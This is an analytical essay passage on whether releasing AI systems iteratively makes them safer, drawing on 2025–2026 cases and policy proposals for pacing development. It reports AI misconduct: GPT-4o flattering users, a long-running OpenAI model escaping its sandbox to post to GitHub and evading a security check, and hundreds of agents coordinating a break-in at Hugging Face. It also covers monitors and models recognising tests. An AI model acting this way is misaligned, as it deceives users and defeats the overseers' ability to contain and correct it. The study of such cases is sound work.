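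In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their main answer is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and pay for hospitals and power grids to find their security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because one leak or cheaper training method could defeat the policy. They concede that limits on access might help briefly, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from their forecast.

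Resilience would make more failures survivable, leaving more room to learn from releasing AI systems. But it would do little against an AI that could overpower the people defending themselves.

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in 2023, takes both sides' fears seriously. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, a world under central control. She criticises AI safety advocates for favouring stasis when they call for licences to train advanced models or for fewer leading projects. But she thinks superhuman AI could also end dynamism by taking power itself, helping a few people take it, or leading humanity to give up control gradually. Hoffman wants AI to increase human agency, so he has reason to share that fear.

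Toner favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits. She values open models but wants some "precautionary friction" before companies publish the most advanced ones. She admits she does not really have solutions. Her proposals would help outsiders discover failures but leave open who would stop a developer that continued despite known failures.

### Five conditions for learning from release

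These arguments suggest five conditions under which learning from release makes AI safer:

1. Failures carry over. The faults of one system have to resemble those of the next closely enough for the lessons to apply.
2. Someone notices them, including faults that users enjoy or that an AI hides.
3. People can reverse them. The developer has to be able to withdraw the system, and the harm it has already done has to be something society can recover from.
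4. The developer repairs them before it releases something more powerful. Otherwise old faults accumulate in systems that can do more damage.
5. They can lead the developer to stop. Mowshowitz says that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" people use it partly to work out when to do so.

OpenAI's 2025 statement does the least to meet the last condition. Its limits restrict who may use a dangerous model, but none commits the company to stop building stronger ones. A model can also cause harm inside the company that made it, so withholding its release does not remove the danger.

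### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's method had an early test on April 25, 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users soon complained. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. By Tuesday it had finished for all free users and expected to finish for paying users that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The withdrawal took about four days from the release.

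Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenAI had told testers to look at tone and style without specifically asking about sycophancy. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the favourable numbers over the testers. This case is therefore weaker evidence for the value of release than the grandmother trick, because OpenAI could have caught the fault by taking its testers more seriously.

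OpenAI said that it had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. This is a problem for Hoffman's argument because he relies on users' reactions to correct AI, and here they helped cause the flattery. People often approve of answers that are bad for them. Many users objected this time because the flattery was so obvious, but a milder version might have earned good ratings and no complaints.

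OpenAI could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own computers, but it could not undo whatever people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, the update would have seriously harmed 500 of them. Slow adoption did not protect these people, because they were already using ChatGPT when the update arrived.

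The lessons about testing could apply even to very different models. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, to give testers' hands-on checks more weight, and to add an optional trial phase before release. It also said it would change its training methods to steer models away from sycophancy.

The repair was less complete, because going back to the old version removed the worst of the flattery but not the tendency behind it. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that sycophancy was still a problem, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

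OpenAI showed that it would withdraw a release, but this withdrawal was easy. It had an earlier version ready, and many users were asking for the change. It did not have to give up a profitable model that people liked, or delay the next one.

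## What releases revealed in 2026, and Hoffman's answer to calls for slowing down

In 2026 the leading companies held back models that were much harder to give up than an update that flattered users. In April Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was too dangerous for general release. About two months later it added safeguards and sold access to anyone willing to pay. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called this a routine of "scare, hype, release". He traced the routine back to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, and noted that Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and others behind that announcement had since moved to Anthropic. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warnings about Mythos.

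Marcus is right that a warning can also serve as advertising. But his argument that the panic was unfounded because the world had not ended is weak, since most people could not use the model. The version Anthropic sold also had safeguards that the earlier one lacked. Whether the two months made the release safer depends on what Anthropic learned from the first users and how well those safeguards work.

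### Replaying old conversations

By June OpenAI was looking for faults in new models by replaying past conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes a recent conversation, removes the existing model's answer and has the new model write its own. Software then searches the new answers for bad behaviour and counts how often it occurs. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details.

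To test the method, OpenAI recorded in advance how often it expected GPT-5.4 Thinking to show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about its tools. It made similar estimates for earlier models in hindsight. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. With the median error, a fault with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated at 15 or about 7. For behaviours whose rate changed substantially between models, replay still predicted the new rate much better than the difficult prompts OpenAI was using for launch decisions.

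Replay also makes tests harder to recognise. Models often recognise a test and may behave differently during one, a problem that better test questions may not solve. GPT-5.2 identified conventional tests almost every time, but it labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled.

These results support Hoffman's argument because OpenAI could build this test only after many people had used its earlier models. They also weaken it, because once OpenAI has those conversations, it can find many of a new model's faults without exposing the public to them. The only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in this traffic was GPT-5.1's habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. After the release, OpenAI concluded that replay would have caught this beforehand.

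The method cannot measure faults that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of including it. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week. Old conversations also may not show what people will ask of a more capable model, so developers can still learn things from a release that they cannot learn from replay.

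Outsiders can run a less accurate version with public data. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Outside researchers could therefore partly check the company's figures, which they could not do for GPT-3.

OpenAI also used 120,000 sessions its employees had with GPT-5.4 to predict how coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, would behave when based on GPT-5.5. A second AI model imitated that software, so the agents could not damage live systems. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This is evidence against extrapolating from Hoffman's 2023 observation that models had so far become easier to align as they grew.

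### A long-running model inside OpenAI

On July 20 OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited use inside the company, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

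In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour getting out of its restricted environment, then posted the results to GitHub. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security check. OpenAI wrote that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

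OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

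This is good evidence for learning from limited use, because OpenAI noticed the faults and worked on them before giving more people access. But OpenAI published no counts, and it rated the severity of the faults itself. Its low-severity examples included a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine.

OpenAI also could not take back what the model had posted. It closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six successive record entries cited it. The leak did little harm because the idea was a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, but a dangerous result would have been just as hard to recall.

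OpenAI said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But the users were its own staff, working under monitoring, and the GitHub post happened during an internal evaluation. Long tasks revealed these faults, and OpenAI found them without the large and varied public that Hoffman's argument relies on. The case supports small trials that a developer can stop, but provides little evidence about the benefits of wide release.

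### The break-in at Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

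The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. In Stanford HAI's panel discussion *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to meet a goal, but she thought the scale and complexity of the coordination stood out. Rob Reich, a political scientist on the same panel, worried most about what looked like deliberate deception. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

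Holding back a public release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents did the damage during testing. So a developer that relies on release decisions for safety can act too late. But the incident fits Boaz Barak's expectation that misaligned AIs will reveal themselves through smaller failures before they can cause a catastrophe. Investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done because the agents did not hide it well enough.

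The incident gives less reason for confidence in repairs. By July 20 OpenAI had been running its long-horizon model under new safeguards for several weeks, but either those safeguards did not cover the agents under evaluation or they were not enough to stop them. Then another agent escaped a training environment, and in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause was a stronger response than anything OpenAI had promised in its 2025 statement, and it responded to at least the third case that year of the company's agents escaping an environment built to contain them.

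### How long a repair can take

A repair is less useful if much stronger models arrive before the developer finishes it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a developer who takes that long to make a repair will have to apply it to models that handle tasks twice as long. Task length would grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, faster than the roughly fourfold a year that Barak cited in 2025. It would grow more than fivefold in nine months, the time OpenAI took to release GPT-2.

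In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not represent ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

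If Naam is right, developers have more time for many repairs than the 3.6-month figure suggests. That is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can often tell whether a break-in has worked, as it can on a benchmark with checkable answers. Task length doesn't measure danger, and AI may also help developers make repairs faster. But in OpenAI's experience, a more persistent model had more opportunities to do something unwanted.

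### Proposals for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. On September 11 Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

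Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, made his own case that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast, and the July attack did nothing on that scale. But he was right to separate the agents' bad behaviour from their limited ability to do harm, since the next group might be more capable.

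He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Hoffman's view that people learn about AI from real systems. But Amodei argues that they also need time to use what they learn, and much of that study does not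 require a public release.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development more generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it to improve future ones, according to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

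At METR's rate, task length grows by about 9% in 14 days and 30% in six weeks. The 14-day wait could still be useful, because it stops a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor and gives people some time to examine the model. Amodei acknowledged that the wait was much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed in the same essay.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, or AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Constantin noted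 that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan does not go nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

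Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he accepts that for today's systems "safeguards do solve most of the problems", apart from the economic and social effects. This significantly supports the case for correcting current models as people use them, because Mowshowitz is a critic of OpenAI's philosophy and was writing months after the Hugging Face attack.

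### Hoffman's answers

On September 16, Hoffman published *AI for All Americans* (2026) in response to Amodei's first essay. He wrote that AI poses "genuine existential risk" and applauded Amodei's call to slow advances in the most powerful models and Altman's agreement that developers should pace their work. But he objected that an agreement on pace would not ensure that ordinary Americans share in the benefits. He thought companies and governments could also negotiate how to share the benefits. For example, he wanted local communities to decide whether to accept a data centre and on what terms.

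He rejected two extremes. He criticised accelerationists who believe that "speed is safety" and expect other people to bear the consequences. He also opposed a moratorium, again because he expected bad actors and hostile countries to gain from it.

Most of this is consistent with what Hoffman said in 2023, though he was now more direct about the existential risk. Amodei's plan does not halt development, and one of the main reasons for it is self-improving AI, an area where Hoffman had already urged great caution.

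He can also reject "speed is safety" without giving up his claim that innovation produces safety features. Engineers may need to keep developing a technology to make it safer, but they do not have to do so as fast as possible. Still, *Superagency* expressed little hope for coordination, whereas in September Hoffman wrote that Altman's agreement with Amodei "shows that collaboration is possible". If rival companies can agree to slow down, his objection that only careful companies would slow down is weaker, although it still applies to developers outside the agreement.

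He sounded less favourable to slowing down at a Fortune conference on December 7, where he said, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). Lichtenberg's summary, that Hoffman "still doesn't want anyone to slow down", goes further than the quotation.

Hoffman expected a "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and pointed to October attacks that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He said he had no inside information, but thought the attackers were probably Iranian and had used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. France blamed a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Hoffman proposed putting more computing power and work into defence, much the same answer he had given about open models in 2023. A slowdown by a few companies would not stop attackers from using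 existing open models.

Hoffman's remark about prediction does not answer the main argument for pacing. Amodei wants time to study models, repair their faults and let outsiders check the repairs, and none of that requires an accurate forecast. Hoffman told the same audience that 2029 will be "chaotic". If he is right, developers will face more unforeseen faults and need more time to repair them.
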